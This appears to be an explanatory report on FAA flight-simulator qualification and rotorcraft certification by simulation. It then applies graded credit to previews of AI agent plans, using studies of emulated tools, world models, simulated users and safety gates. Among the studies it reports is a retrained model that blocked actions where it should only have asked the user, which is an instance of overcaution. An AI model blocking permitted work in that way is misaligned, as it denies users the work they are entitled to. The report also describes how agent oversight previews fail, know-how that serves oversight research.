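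The aircraft can change as well, or its manufacturer can revise the flight data. A sponsor that learns of new data on performance or handling must tell the FAA within 10 days. Within 45 days it must say when it will add the data to the simulator, or explain why it won't. A simulator can therefore keep its level while its model falls behind the aircraft. If safety of flight is at risk, the FAA can issue a directive requiring every affected sponsor to update its simulators, even those otherwise held to an older standard.

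### How a simulator loses its qualification

Some events cancel a qualification automatically, and the FAA can also withdraw one.

| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| The sponsor misses the yearly tests or a required FAA evaluation | Automatic loss |
| Someone moves the simulator and installs it elsewhere, at any distance | Automatic loss |
| The master test guide goes missing and the sponsor does not replace it within 30 days | Automatic loss |
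| No approved training programme uses the simulator for 12 months, and no pilot vouches for it | Automatic loss |
| The FAA finds that the simulator no longer meets its standard | Notice to the sponsor, at least 7 days to respond, and loss at least 30 days after the final decision |
| The FAA finds an emergency | Immediate loss |

Even a move to another room in the same building counts, presumably because technicians have to dismantle the machine and align it again. The rule on unused simulators is much looser, requiring only one use in 12 months, with no minimum number of hours. For its additional simulators, the sponsor can instead get a written statement from a pilot who has flown the real aircraft in the past year and judges that the simulator still represents it.

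Under the ordinary procedure, a simulator the FAA considers substandard can remain qualified for a month or more after the FAA finds a fault, and an appeal suspends the decision for longer. The ban on using broken parts still applies during that time.

To get a lost qualification back, the sponsor must pass a full or partial evaluation, unless the FAA decides that none is necessary. The FAA considers how many evaluations and quarterly inspections the sponsor missed and how well it looked after the device. The FAA carried out just over 200 of these evaluations from 2019 through 2024.

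The standard a simulator must meet also depends on how long it has been unqualified. Suppose an airline qualified an A320 simulator at Level D in 2010 and later put it in storage. If the airline restores the qualification within two years, the simulator has to meet only the 2010 standard. After two years or more, it has to meet the current standard, including the 2016 requirements for upset training, which could mean a costly upgrade.

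### More simulators, the same number of staff

The FAA's repeat visits, called continuing evaluations, usually take about a day. Inspectors review the faults the sponsor has logged, run some tests, and verify a selection of the sponsor's results. A pass means the simulator still meets the standard it first qualified under, which may not be the latest one.

While the fleet grew from 190 simulators in 1990 to 1,181 by the end of 2025, the staff of the FAA's National Simulator Program rose from 23 to 25, according to GAO. Of those 25, 14 were inspectors and five were engineers. The number of simulators per staff member rose from about 8 to 47.

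The programme averaged about 825 evaluations a year from 2019 through 2024, and the total stayed fairly steady while the fleet grew. These were the main types over the six years:

| Type of evaluation | Number, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|
| Initial | About 450 |
| Continuing, on site | More than 3,300 |
| Remote, during the pandemic | 785 |
| After a modification | 160 |
| To restore a lost qualification | Just over 200 |

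In 2019 the FAA began to extend the interval between continuing evaluations from the standard 12 months to as many as 36 for simulators with good records. Evaluating all 1,181 simulators every three years would reduce the number of evaluations from 1,181 a year to about 394.

The FAA decides which simulators qualify for the scheme by giving each one a risk score based on how many faults inspectors have found, how serious they were, and how the sponsor has performed across all its simulators. A simulator needs at least one continuing evaluation before it can enter. If it then does badly, the FAA can shorten the interval, such as from 24 months to 12, or from 12 to 6. The FAA treats the detailed criteria as sensitive and doesn't publish them.

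Spending fewer inspection days on reliable simulators is sensible, but longer intervals weaken the evidence behind the score. The FAA concentrates on the last three to five evaluations, which span two to four years with yearly visits but would span six to twelve with visits every 36 months. The simulator's software and maintenance staff might have changed since the oldest of those evaluations. The sponsor would still run its yearly tests, but the FAA would learn less about whether it was doing them well.

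GAO does not compare how many faults inspectors found in simulators on longer and shorter inspection intervals, so its audit cannot show whether the scheme has let simulators deteriorate. The FAA might be able to find out from its own records by checking whether inspectors find more faults in the same simulators after it extends their intervals.

### What sponsors told the auditors

GAO interviewed 10 sponsors, including Airbus, American Airlines, CAE and FlightSafety International. The 10 own or operate more than 62 percent of the simulators, but GAO did not choose them to be representative. Several agreed with the FAA that the longer intervals are a valuable way to balance oversight against limited staff. Six complained about how the FAA decides on the intervals, one praised its communication, and three did not comment on it directly.

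| Complaint | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| They did not know how the FAA chose simulators or what criteria it used | 4 |
| The lack of communication could create safety problems | 2 |
| They could not properly correct the information behind a decision | 2 |

Some sponsors made more than one complaint. One of the two sponsors with safety concerns had asked the FAA to remove its simulators from the scheme because it wanted more oversight. The FAA told GAO that it would not consider such requests, since the scheme is meant to reduce the number of evaluations. The other sponsor had increased its own internal evaluations to compensate. These complaints deserve weight because inspections take a simulator out of service, so companies have little commercial reason to ask for more of them.

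Another sponsor said that some findings behind its score were wrong, and that the FAA doesn't recalculate a score after learning that a finding was a mistake or that the sponsor fixed the fault during the visit. If so, a good simulator could stay on a short inspection interval because of a clerical error, taking up days that inspectors could spend on a worse one.

The FAA replied that it makes these decisions alone, based on how the simulator and its sponsor perform, and doesn't need sponsors' input. It said that sponsors can raise concerns during evaluations or ask for a consultation, and that informal feedback has generally been positive. But by the time of an evaluation, the FAA has already set the interval. GAO recommended that the FAA create a way to explain the process to sponsors and hear from them. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, agreed.

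The FAA could hear from sponsors without letting them choose their own intervals. A sponsor could correct a factual error without learning the exact criteria, and the FAA could refuse requests for longer intervals while granting requests for shorter ones.

### Inspectors who have not flown the aircraft

FAA inspectors are pilots, and part of their job is to judge whether a simulator flies like the real aircraft. GAO calculated that the simulator fleet replicates more than 230 aircraft models, which would require about 110 type ratings. The inspectors collectively hold about 35. Those cover the most common aircraft, including the Airbus and Boeing narrow-body airliners, so an inspector with the right rating may well evaluate the first officer's A320 simulator, but a simulator of a rare business jet is less likely to get an inspector rated on that aircraft.

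The FAA partly fills the gap by getting help from its field offices and hiring people with the missing expertise. It also requires sponsors to provide pilots who know the aircraft. FAA officials argue that an inspector's most important skill is evaluating any simulator against the written standard. According to GAO, new inspectors learn this through a two-week course, three to six months of supervised work, and at least a year of continuing evaluations before they begin training for initial evaluations.

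The officials' argument is convincing for measured tests, because an inspector who has never flown the aircraft can still see whether a curve stays within its tolerance. It is weaker for motion and stalls, where the FAA relies heavily on pilots' impressions. For an uncommon aircraft, the only person present who knows how it feels to fly may work for the company whose certificate is at stake.

The audit identified two other gaps that the FAA has not closed. Its inspectors will need to learn how to evaluate new kinds of simulator once standards for them exist, and the programme lacks people skilled in writing standards. One official said the FAA had never made this skill a priority or opened new positions for it. GAO's second recommendation was to develop a process for closing all the gaps that threaten the programme's work, and the department agreed to this too.

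### New technology under an old standard

The shortage of people who write standards matters because Part 60 has no standards for some devices manufacturers now build. Regulators have been approving these devices through exceptions and temporary rules.

Headsets are one example. The FAA uses the term extended reality to cover augmented reality, which adds digital images to the user's view of the real world; virtual reality, which replaces that view; and mixed reality, which combines the two. One sponsor told GAO it uses extended reality to fill a flight deck with virtual smoke, because real smoke in a simulator would be unsafe.

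The FAA has qualified two simulators that use extended reality, which GAO does not name. It did so under a power it gave itself in 2016 to approve deviations, mainly to keep up with changing international standards and to spare sponsors duplicate testing by several authorities. FAA officials told GAO that they can approve extended reality when it departs only slightly from the standard. That reasoning fits a headset added to an ordinary simulator better than a headset that replaces most of the flight deck.

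The FAA considers it too early to write permanent standards for headsets, because the technology is still changing and the agency has not finished its own comparison of headsets with a full flight simulator. The small studies of headset training so far support that caution.

Part 60 has separate standards for helicopters and aeroplanes but none for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically like a helicopter and cruise on wings like an aeroplane. In November 2024 the FAA adopted a ten-year special regulation under which manufacturers propose qualification standards for simulators of their own aircraft. The FAA publishes the proposals for comment, and the manufacturers revise them. The FAA will also collect data on how the simulators perform in tasks such as hovering and landing. It plans to use the results for a permanent standard, which it can propose before the ten years are up.

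When its existing specifications don't cover a technology or aircraft, EASA sets extra requirements called special conditions. EASA warns that the first set, for helicopter trainers with headsets and short-travel motion platforms, may not suit a device that has no motion, uses other components or represents another aircraft. From 2028 the new EU specifications will include provisions for extended reality, so fewer headset devices should need special conditions.

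| Route | Who proposes the standard | What it covers | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA deviation | Sponsor or manufacturer | One simulator, or several from the same manufacturer | It stays on the certificate, though the FAA can end or revise it if a new standard conflicts |
| FAA powered-lift rule | Aircraft manufacturer, with public comment | Simulators of new powered-lift aircraft | A permanent standard based on the data collected |
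| EASA special conditions | A device manufacturer, for the first set | A narrow combination of device and technology | The 2028 specifications for extended reality |

### What flexibility costs

In 2025, a committee of FAA and industry representatives recommended that the FAA make wider use of deviations and international standards, both to qualify simulators and to decide how airlines may use them. If the FAA had to finish a new standard first, pilots would wait years for training such as the smoke exercise, and the FAA would have to write the standard with little experience of the devices. A standard written too early could also favour the first manufacturer's design.

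A training rule that accepts "Level C or higher" doesn't distinguish a simulator that met every Level C test from one that the FAA approved with a deviation. Even with the deviation listed on the certificate, an examiner or a foreign authority would still have to find out what it changed and whether the change matters for the task. Narrow special conditions keep the meaning of a level from becoming too broad, but they make devices of the same level harder to compare.

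The powered-lift process handles this trade-off best. Other companies can see and criticise each proposed standard, and the FAA intends to replace the separate standards with a common one. But the process is slow, and in the early years simulators of two powered-lift aircraft may have to meet quite different requirements.

Two headset simulators in a fleet of 1,181 only slightly weaken the meaning of a qualification level, but dozens, each with its own deviation, would weaken it more. The FAA can prevent that by turning what it learns from the first approvals into a published standard, though the programme currently lacks the staff to write one.

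## Simulation accepted in place of flight tests

An aircraft manufacturer can use simulation to show that a new aircraft meets a safety rule. The manufacturer seeks evidence credit, which is permission to count a simulated result in place of a test in the real aircraft. Unlike training credit, evidence credit does not depend on anyone learning from the simulation.

Accuracy matters more when a simulation replaces a flight test than when it replaces training hours. The personal computers in the Illinois experiment were poor copies of an aircraft and still saved students about four hours of flying. A poor copy is little use as evidence in place of a flight test, because the authority needs the right answer about the aircraft. A calculation on an office computer can be excellent evidence if it gets that answer right, even with no cockpit or pilot.

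A supervising captain may catch a bad habit that a pilot learned in a simulator, but if an authority accepts a wrong simulated result as evidence, the error becomes part of the aircraft's approval and affects everyone who flies that type. A plan preview also serves as evidence, because the manager who watches an AI system move customer records on a copy of the database is deciding whether to allow the real move, not learning how to do it.

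### "Equal in accuracy"

Helicopters have a detailed published process for accepting simulation as certification evidence. A manufacturer must show that each new type meets the authority's safety requirements. *Challenges and opportunities offered by flight certification of rotorcraft by simulation* (Quaranta, van 't Hoff, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the longest and most expensive part of certification, mainly because of ground and flight testing. Some of the flights are also dangerous, such as those in which test pilots deliberately fail an engine or a control system.

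EASA's rules already leave room for simulation. A manufacturer can prove that a helicopter meets the flight requirements by testing it, or by calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". An FAA advisory circular counts flight simulation as a calculation. But the phrase "equal in accuracy" is open to interpretation, and authorities have judged simulations case by case. The notice *Certification by Simulation for Rotorcraft Flight Aspects (CSRFA)* in CORDIS, the EU's research database, invited industry and researchers to work with EASA on a standard process.

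The resulting project ran from 2018 to 2024, with EASA and the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters as associate partners. Its team published draft guidance in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues, 2023), then a fuller version in the book *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis* (Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues, 2025).

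### From a rule to a simulation

The process starts with one certification rule, such as the requirement that a helicopter stay controllable in wind. The company decides what the simulation should contribute to proving compliance. It then writes down how accurate the simulation must be and agrees on this with the authority before developing the three parts of the system.

| Part | What it does | What the company checks |
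|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation model | Calculates how the helicopter flies | Its steady flight, stability and response to the controls, compared with flight data |
| Flight simulator | Lets a pilot fly the model | Whether the controls, view and motion lead the pilot to fly as in the aircraft |
| Flight-test measurement system | Records what the real helicopter does | How large its own errors are |

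A company can leave out the simulator if the rule doesn't require a pilot's judgment. It always needs the measurement system, because nobody can determine a model's accuracy to within 2 percent if the instruments on the real helicopter are off by 5 percent.

Finally, the company assesses how far it can trust the results, presents its case to the authority and runs the simulated certification tests. The 2023 draft listed those tests before the uncertainty assessment. The book lists them last, which is better, because a company that already has a favourable result has a reason to judge the model that produced it leniently.

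### Influence

Influence is the extent to which a certification decision rests on simulation. Padfield and colleagues define four levels.

| Level | Name | Use of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | De-risking | Practising flight-test procedures and finding possible hazards beforehand |
| I2 | Critical point analysis | Choosing which conditions to test in flight |
| I3 | Partial credit | Replacing some of the flight tests for a rule |
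| I4 | Full credit | Replacing all the certification flight tests for a rule |

The company can raise or lower the level later. If a model turns out worse than hoped, the simulation can still help plan the flight tests it was meant to replace.

### Predictability

Predictability describes how far the company's predictions reach beyond its test data. The domain of validation covers the conditions in which flight or ground tests have confirmed the model, and the domain of extrapolation covers the conditions outside it where the company still wants to make predictions.

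| Level | Where the predictions lie |
|---|---|
| P1 | Entirely between conditions that tests have confirmed |
| P2 | Mostly between them, with limited extrapolation |
| P3 | Partly between them, with extensive extrapolation |
| P4 | Entirely outside the test data |

A higher P number means weaker support from tests. Level P2 covers all the extrapolation that EASA's helicopter guidance already accepts. Similarly, the FAA's rule of thumb is that a manufacturer can usually extrapolate a helicopter's controllability up to 2,000 feet above its highest test site.

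Extrapolation is acceptable only where the model's physical assumptions still hold. They would not hold, for example, if a rotor blade stalled and the model did not include stalling. The book advises companies to extrapolate from several test points, work out what causes the results to vary, and consider how those causes might change beyond the data.

### Credibility

Credibility is how far the company and the authority can trust the simulation for the rule in question. It depends on how closely the simulation matches test data, how much experience the company has with similar predictions, and how well the company understands the physics outside the tested range. The book acknowledges that prior experience can mislead, because it may not apply to a new design.

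For rules with a numerical limit, Padfield and colleagues propose a confidence ratio:

CR = M / U

M is the margin between the predicted result and the limit. U is the uncertainty in the prediction, in the same units. If a helicopter has 6 percentage points of control travel to spare and the prediction is uncertain by 4, the ratio M/U is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the uncertainty is larger than the margin.

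The uncertainty has several sources. The company may know the helicopter's moments of inertia, which affect how quickly it turns, only to within about 5 percent. Flight instruments and the numerical methods that solve the model's equations also have errors, and the model itself is a simplification. Engineers can run the model many times with different input values to see how errors in the input data affect the answer.

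A company that uses simulation in place of flight tests has to distinguish random variation from ignorance. Small differences between helicopters from the same factory are random, and a company with enough measurements can estimate how often each value occurs. If a quantity is poorly understood, the company may know only that its value lies within a range. Padfield and colleagues warn against treating every value in that range as equally likely, because that assumes information the company doesn't have and makes the uncertainty look too small.

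The minimum ratio rises with both influence and predictability level. The table below combines two of the book's examples, one giving the confidence required for each combination and the other giving the corresponding ratios.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1, de-risking | Above 1.0 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| I2, critical point analysis | Above 1.0 | Above 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
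| I3, partial credit | Above 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| I4, full credit | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

Padfield and colleagues describe these figures as purely illustrative and don't derive them from theory or accident data. The direction is sensible, but nobody has shown that 1.4 is enough for full credit with no test data, or that 1.1 is too little.

Some rules depend on a pilot's opinion and have no margin to calculate. For these, the book suggests requiring three or more test pilots to agree on the simulator's suitability and on the performance achieved in it.

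### A helicopter hovering in wind

One of the book's examples concerns the rule that a large helicopter must remain controllable near the ground in winds of at least 17 knots from any direction. The tail rotor pushes sideways to stop the helicopter turning, and the pilot adjusts that push with pedals. In some winds, air from the main rotor disturbs the tail rotor, and the pilot can run out of pedal travel.

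The company first uses the simulation to search for the worst combinations of wind, weight and balance, including many that nobody has flown. This is critical point analysis entirely outside the test data (I2, P4). The company then seeks full credit for the simulation in selected conditions, supported by flight tests in others (I4, P3).

Each part of the system needs particular features for this task:

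- The model must capture how air from the main rotor interacts with the ground, the fuselage and the tail rotor. This may require detailed airflow calculations, which engineers have to simplify before the simulator can use them in real time.
- The simulator needs finely textured ground, so that the pilot can see small movements, and perhaps a motion platform.
- The measurement system needs trials beside a pace car, a vehicle driven at a known speed, because ordinary airspeed sensors work poorly when a helicopter is flying slowly. It should also record how the tail rotor blades move.

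The company compares the model with flight data using tolerances it has agreed with the authority. The book's examples are 10 percent of the measured control position, half a degree for the helicopter's attitude, and 0.05 for relative damping, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away. If results fall outside these tolerances, the company may have to do more work on the model or return to flight testing.

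Suppose the authority wants 10 percent of pedal travel left in reserve. The figures below are invented, but the ratios follow from the formula. Full credit at P3 requires a ratio of at least 1.25.

| Wind from | Pedal travel left | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 30% | 20 points | 5 points | 4.0 | Simulation could replace the test |
| Right | 16% | 6 points | 4 points | 1.5 | Simulation could replace the test |
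| Left | 15% | 5 points | 4.4 points | 1.14 | Not enough for full credit |

For the wind from the left, the company could fly the test, reduce the uncertainty to 4 points with better data, or lower the helicopter's maximum weight until the margin reached 5.5 points.

The example also shows why matching the aircraft within tolerance isn't enough. With the wind from the left, the pedals are at 85 percent of their travel. A 10 percent tolerance on that position is 8.5 points, so a model could be within tolerance and still be wrong by more than the 5-point margin. Padfield and colleagues say tolerances may need to be tighter close to a limit.

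The lower ratio for critical point analysis is harder to justify, even though test pilots will fly the conditions that the simulation picks out. If the model misses the most dangerous wind direction, the company may never test it, and the rest of the flight programme could still look reassuring. A company could reduce this risk by adding some conditions that its test pilots choose without seeing the model's results.

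### What authorities have accepted

The guidance has no legal force. Padfield and colleagues offer it for debate before authorities consider any formal acceptance, and hope it will eventually become an official means of showing compliance. They point out that no formal standards yet exist for qualifying the simulation tools and data the process uses. EASA took part in the project, including by providing a test pilot for simulator trials, but its participation does not amount to approval.

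No authority appears to have announced evidence credit under this process by October 2026. Authorities accept simulation as evidence in other ways. The FAA's flight-test guide for large aeroplanes, for example, treats simulation as one element in an airworthiness decision, and possibly the only one in some cases. A manufacturer can also ask an authority to accept a simulation under the existing helicopter rules, but it would have to persuade the authority on the facts of its own case because it can't cite the book as an approved method.

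The evidence behind the process is limited too. The project tried out parts of it in three case studies, on low-speed flight, rejected take-offs and stability. It had no specific uncertainty data for them, so it could not fully test the calculation that the confidence ratio depends on.

### Compared with a simulator level

A Level D certificate supports a whole course of training in an A320 simulator, from engine failures to landings. Under the helicopter process, a company has to justify the simulation separately for each rule, so credit for low-speed flight would not automatically extend to engine failures. EASA's grading of separate features also starts from a task, but it covers only what the device must reproduce, whereas the helicopter process also accounts for how much depends on the simulation's result and how far that result lies from the test data.

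The same model can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another. With a confidence ratio of 1.05, a company might reasonably use it to plan a flight test but have to improve it before using it to cancel the test.

This flexibility brings back the bargaining that fixed levels prevent. In the helicopter process, the company proposes its own measures and tolerances and can revise its requirements after seeing results. A company under pressure could loosen a tolerance until its model passed. Padfield and colleagues recommend that the company reach agreement with the authority before each new phase and keep a complete record of changes to the model. Those steps would help most if the authority also had to approve any looser tolerance and see the results that prompted it.

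The confidence ratio also doesn't account for errors the company hasn't thought of. If engineers had varied the inputs to ABX's DC-8 simulator and measured the spread of the results, they might have found little uncertainty, because the model simulated the stall in the same wrong way every time. A flight test of a real stall would have exposed the mistake, so it makes sense to keep some flight tests even when the calculated ratio is high.

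## What graded credit would mean for previews of AI plans

Suppose an AI system has written a plan to move a company's customer records to a new database and then email every customer about the change. The manager who must approve the plan can't recall the emails once they are sent, and a mistake in the data could take days to find.

For a plan preview, credit means the live checks or staged steps that a reviewer can skip because the preview was good. Suppose an AI system plans to move a set of records. Without a preview, the reviewer could make it move 1 percent of them and stop for a check, then 10 percent, then the rest. If she has already watched the whole move succeed on an exact copy, she might drop the first stage.

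### Writing the plan down first

A reviewer can preview a plan only if the system writes it down before acting on it. Eric Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an "open agency model" that separates planning from acting, unlike a single agent that does both and may keep its plans hidden. AI models write many alternative plans in answer to a prompt, and independent evaluators help choose among them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while monitors check the results and guide revisions. Drexler divides up tasks rather than capabilities, so one very capable AI model could fill every role.

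Drexler leaves open how accurate the evaluation has to be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets a demanding standard. In its design, a world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions, and a safety specification states a property the system must have. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

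The specification therefore determines what the preview has to include. If the manager only requires that no record gets lost, a model of the two databases may be enough. If she also requires that no customer gets the email twice, the model must also cover what the email service does when a connection drops halfway through.

### Kinds of preview

Engineers already use several kinds of preview, and they differ in what they leave out.

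| Preview | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A tool lists the changes it would make without making them | Values and failures that appear only during the real run |
| Static check | A program inspects each command before it runs | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
| Rehearsal in a sandbox | The system carries out the plan on a separate copy | Differences between the copy and the original |
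| Emulated tool | Software or a language model writes the reply that the real tool would give | Changes to the data behind the reply |
| Learned world model | An AI model trained on recorded actions predicts the next screen or web page | Details that look minor but decide whether the action is safe |
| Simulated person | A language model plays a customer or user | Behaviour that the language model rarely produces |

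Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers, offers a dry run. It compares the servers a company has with the ones it has asked for and lists what it would create, change or delete. It shows some values, such as a new server's address, only as "known after apply" because the cloud provider has not assigned them yet.

Static checks can take little compute and be fairly reliable. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. The checks on syntax and on the program being called raised no false alarms and caught half of all errors. All the false alarms came from checking a command's options against the tool's help text. But a valid command can still delete the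 wrong table, so this kind of check should get credit only for catching invalid commands.

Emulated tools became well known through ToolEmu (2023), in which a language model imitated tools so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without risking real accounts. Its builders compared their automatic safety evaluator with human evaluation, as *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) notes. Researchers still use the method. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a system that reads a tool's documentation and has a language model write realistic outputs to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools.

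The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains why such predictions might help an agent while it works. Each call to an outside tool changes data the agent can't see directly, so predicting the result first lets the agent plan ahead and check itself.

### Emulated tools: the right reply and the wrong data

If the email service replies "sent", the manager also needs to know whether it marked the right customers as contacted. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction in seven AI models. Each model received the full data held by a simulated application, the code of one of the application's tools, and a request to that tool. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers then compared the predictions with the results of running the code.

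There were 400 requests across 167 applications. A data prediction counted as correct only if everything matched. The last two columns show GLM-5, one of the seven models.

| Changes the request made | Requests | Data correct, range of all seven models | GLM-5: reply correct | GLM-5: data correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 94% | 44% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 81.5% | 14% |
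| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 70% | 28% |

The slight recovery in the last row comes mostly from requests that repeat one simple change many times. Liu and colleagues found that when a request made five or more changes, many models predicted none.

These errors would be hard for a reviewer to notice. For four of the models, when a request involved at least three changes and the predicted data were wrong, the predicted reply was still exactly right 50 to 64 percent of the time. A manager who read only the replies would see a plan that appeared to work.

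The test was harsh in failing a prediction for a single wrong timestamp, even when the model could not have known the time. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. But they received the true state of the data before each request, which kept errors from accumulating. In a preview of a long plan, an error in one step would carry over into the next.

The study also shows that an overall score can mean little, because it depends on the mix of requests. The best of the seven models got the data right for 42.3 percent of all requests. It was always right on the quarter of requests that changed nothing. If three-quarters had changed nothing, it would have scored about 81 percent.

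Recordings of a real tool can make an emulated one more accurate, much as flight data makes for a better flight simulator than the pilots' manual alone. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared emulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded uses of the real ones, half of which had failed. Versions built from data on the real tools' behaviour gave replies roughly three times as similar to the originals as versions built from documentation alone. The latter tended to produce generic error messages where the real service returned specific codes.

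### Predicted screens and web pages

Some AI agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how the screen would change after an action in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. They then gave an agent either the real next screen or a written prediction of it, and compared what the agent chose to do next.

Choices made from the preview and from the real screen matched in 56 percent of cases with one agent and 47 percent with another, up from 50 and 39 percent before training. Both agents used small, older AI models. They might not always have made the same choice twice from the same real screen, so the highest possible match was probably below 100 percent. Even so, a preview that leads to a different next step about half the time deserves little credit for a long plan.

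Other studies measure whether a prediction is believable. *WebWorld* (2026) scores predicted web pages partly by showing a language model one real page and one predicted page and asking which is more realistic. A predicted page could win that comparison even if it showed the wrong price.

*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) shows that a believable prediction can be far from useful. The study asked ten AI models to predict what actions on websites would do and to decide whether an agent should go ahead, ask the user first, or stop. In one case, an agent was about to install a software update from an unverified source. A prediction that the update would install successfully was plausible, but it left out the reason not to install it.

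People judged 86.1 percent of 3,000 predictions plausible. But in cases where the agent should have asked or stopped, the models kept only 23 to 38 percent of the deciding evidence. On a matched set of 300 cases, the larger commercial models GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 let through 11 and 13 percent of the actions they should have held back. Hu and colleagues did not run the commercial models under fully identical conditions, so the figures allow only a rough comparison.

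Hu and colleagues trained two models to keep the evidence, but this did not reliably fix the models' decisions. One of them, Llama, went from keeping 23 percent of the evidence to 88 percent. But when it should have asked the user, the share of cases in which it did so fell from 74 percent to under 1 percent. It blocked those actions instead, although it still let nearly all the safe ones through. Hu and colleagues recovered good average decisions by recalibrating the two models' scores and combining them. They then tested the combined system on 30 sets of three similar cases that differed in what the user had authorised, and it got all three right in only 9 percent of the sets.

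A reviewer who gave credit for plausibility would pass most of these previews. One who gave credit for keeping evidence would pass the retrained Llama, even though it would stop a plan outright when it only needed to ask the manager a question.

### Simulated people

Companies also use language models to play customers when they test customer-service agents. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the same customers as the models in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent stayed the same, so any difference in results came from who played the customer.

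The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with the simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose language models playing the customer than with people. These models gave more information at once, were more polite and complained less. Nearly half the messages from GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators, were polite, compared with 15 percent of the people's. People also sent many short messages, which GPT-4o almost never did.

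Zhou and colleagues combined the measures of behaviour, success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial, instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people were also playing customers, with problems the researchers had written. A customer who has really lost a booking might be even less patient, so the true gap could be wider.

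### Does a preview make an agent safer?

An accurate preview is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In one setup, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, a gate checked each action's predicted result, blocked risky actions and sent them back for the agent to revise.

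They also tampered with the predictions to see whether the content mattered. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on the digital tasks with Qwen3.5-27B.

| What the agent had | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional predictions | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| A gate using predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| A gate using irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| A gate using reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
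| A gate using real results from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions gave the highest safety score, probably because the agent got so little done. Credit based on the safety score alone would have been highest for the worst preview. Running each action in a sandbox, which shows its real effect, was no better than predicting its result. A step could be acceptable while a later step still broke a rule.

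The gate raised the safety scores of all four models by about 3 to 10 points on digital tasks. On household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose for only one of the four. The gate used about six times as much text processing as running without prediction on digital tasks, and three times as much on household ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models could foresee risks. Several became much worse at spotting risks more than one step ahead, though their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Overall accuracy can hide this because, when most steps are safe, a model that calls every step safe is right most of the time. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer a world model's safety.

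### Has anyone proposed graded credit?

As of October 2026, no published scheme appears to grade previews of AI plans and specify which live checks each grade allows a reviewer to skip, though a few proposals come close.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases. This gives the simulation partial credit, since it replaces some but not all of the human tests. They do not say how much smaller the human set could be with a better simulator.

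*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) deals with agents that build machine-learning systems, where each trial can take a lot of computing time. An agent that can predict which version will work better can skip some of the trials. Such predictions get full credit, in that they replace real trials. The stakes are low, though, because a wrong prediction usually leads only to a worse result or wasted time.

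The gate that Zhao and colleagues tested has only two outcomes for each action and does not account for how reliable its predictions are for that kind of action. A graded scheme would, for example, let the gate approve a change to one record but send a change affecting seven linked tables to a person.

### Surroundings that change

There is good reason to doubt that aviation's approach carries over. An aircraft type has a fixed design, and its manufacturer has flight-tested it. The company's database changes all day, so a copy made last night lacks this morning's customers. Parts of the plan's environment, such as how customers react, may never have been measured. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) similarly distinguishes closed worlds, which largely come with a way to check the answer, from open ones, which don't.

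The surroundings don't have to stay fixed if the plan stops when they differ from the preview. In Althoubi's study of automatic code edits, when an instruction identified the place to edit by its line number, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1 percent of files, with no error message. Instructions that quoted the text to replace failed without corrupting the file. A migration plan could likewise list the expected conditions, such as 48,210 records and a particular set of permissions, and stop if anything is different.

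The system can also keep checking its preview while it works. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an AI model predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happened. Ordinary code, not the model, decides whether the comparison counts as evidence for the rules behind later predictions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for world models that can detect and correct departures from what the system is meant to do.

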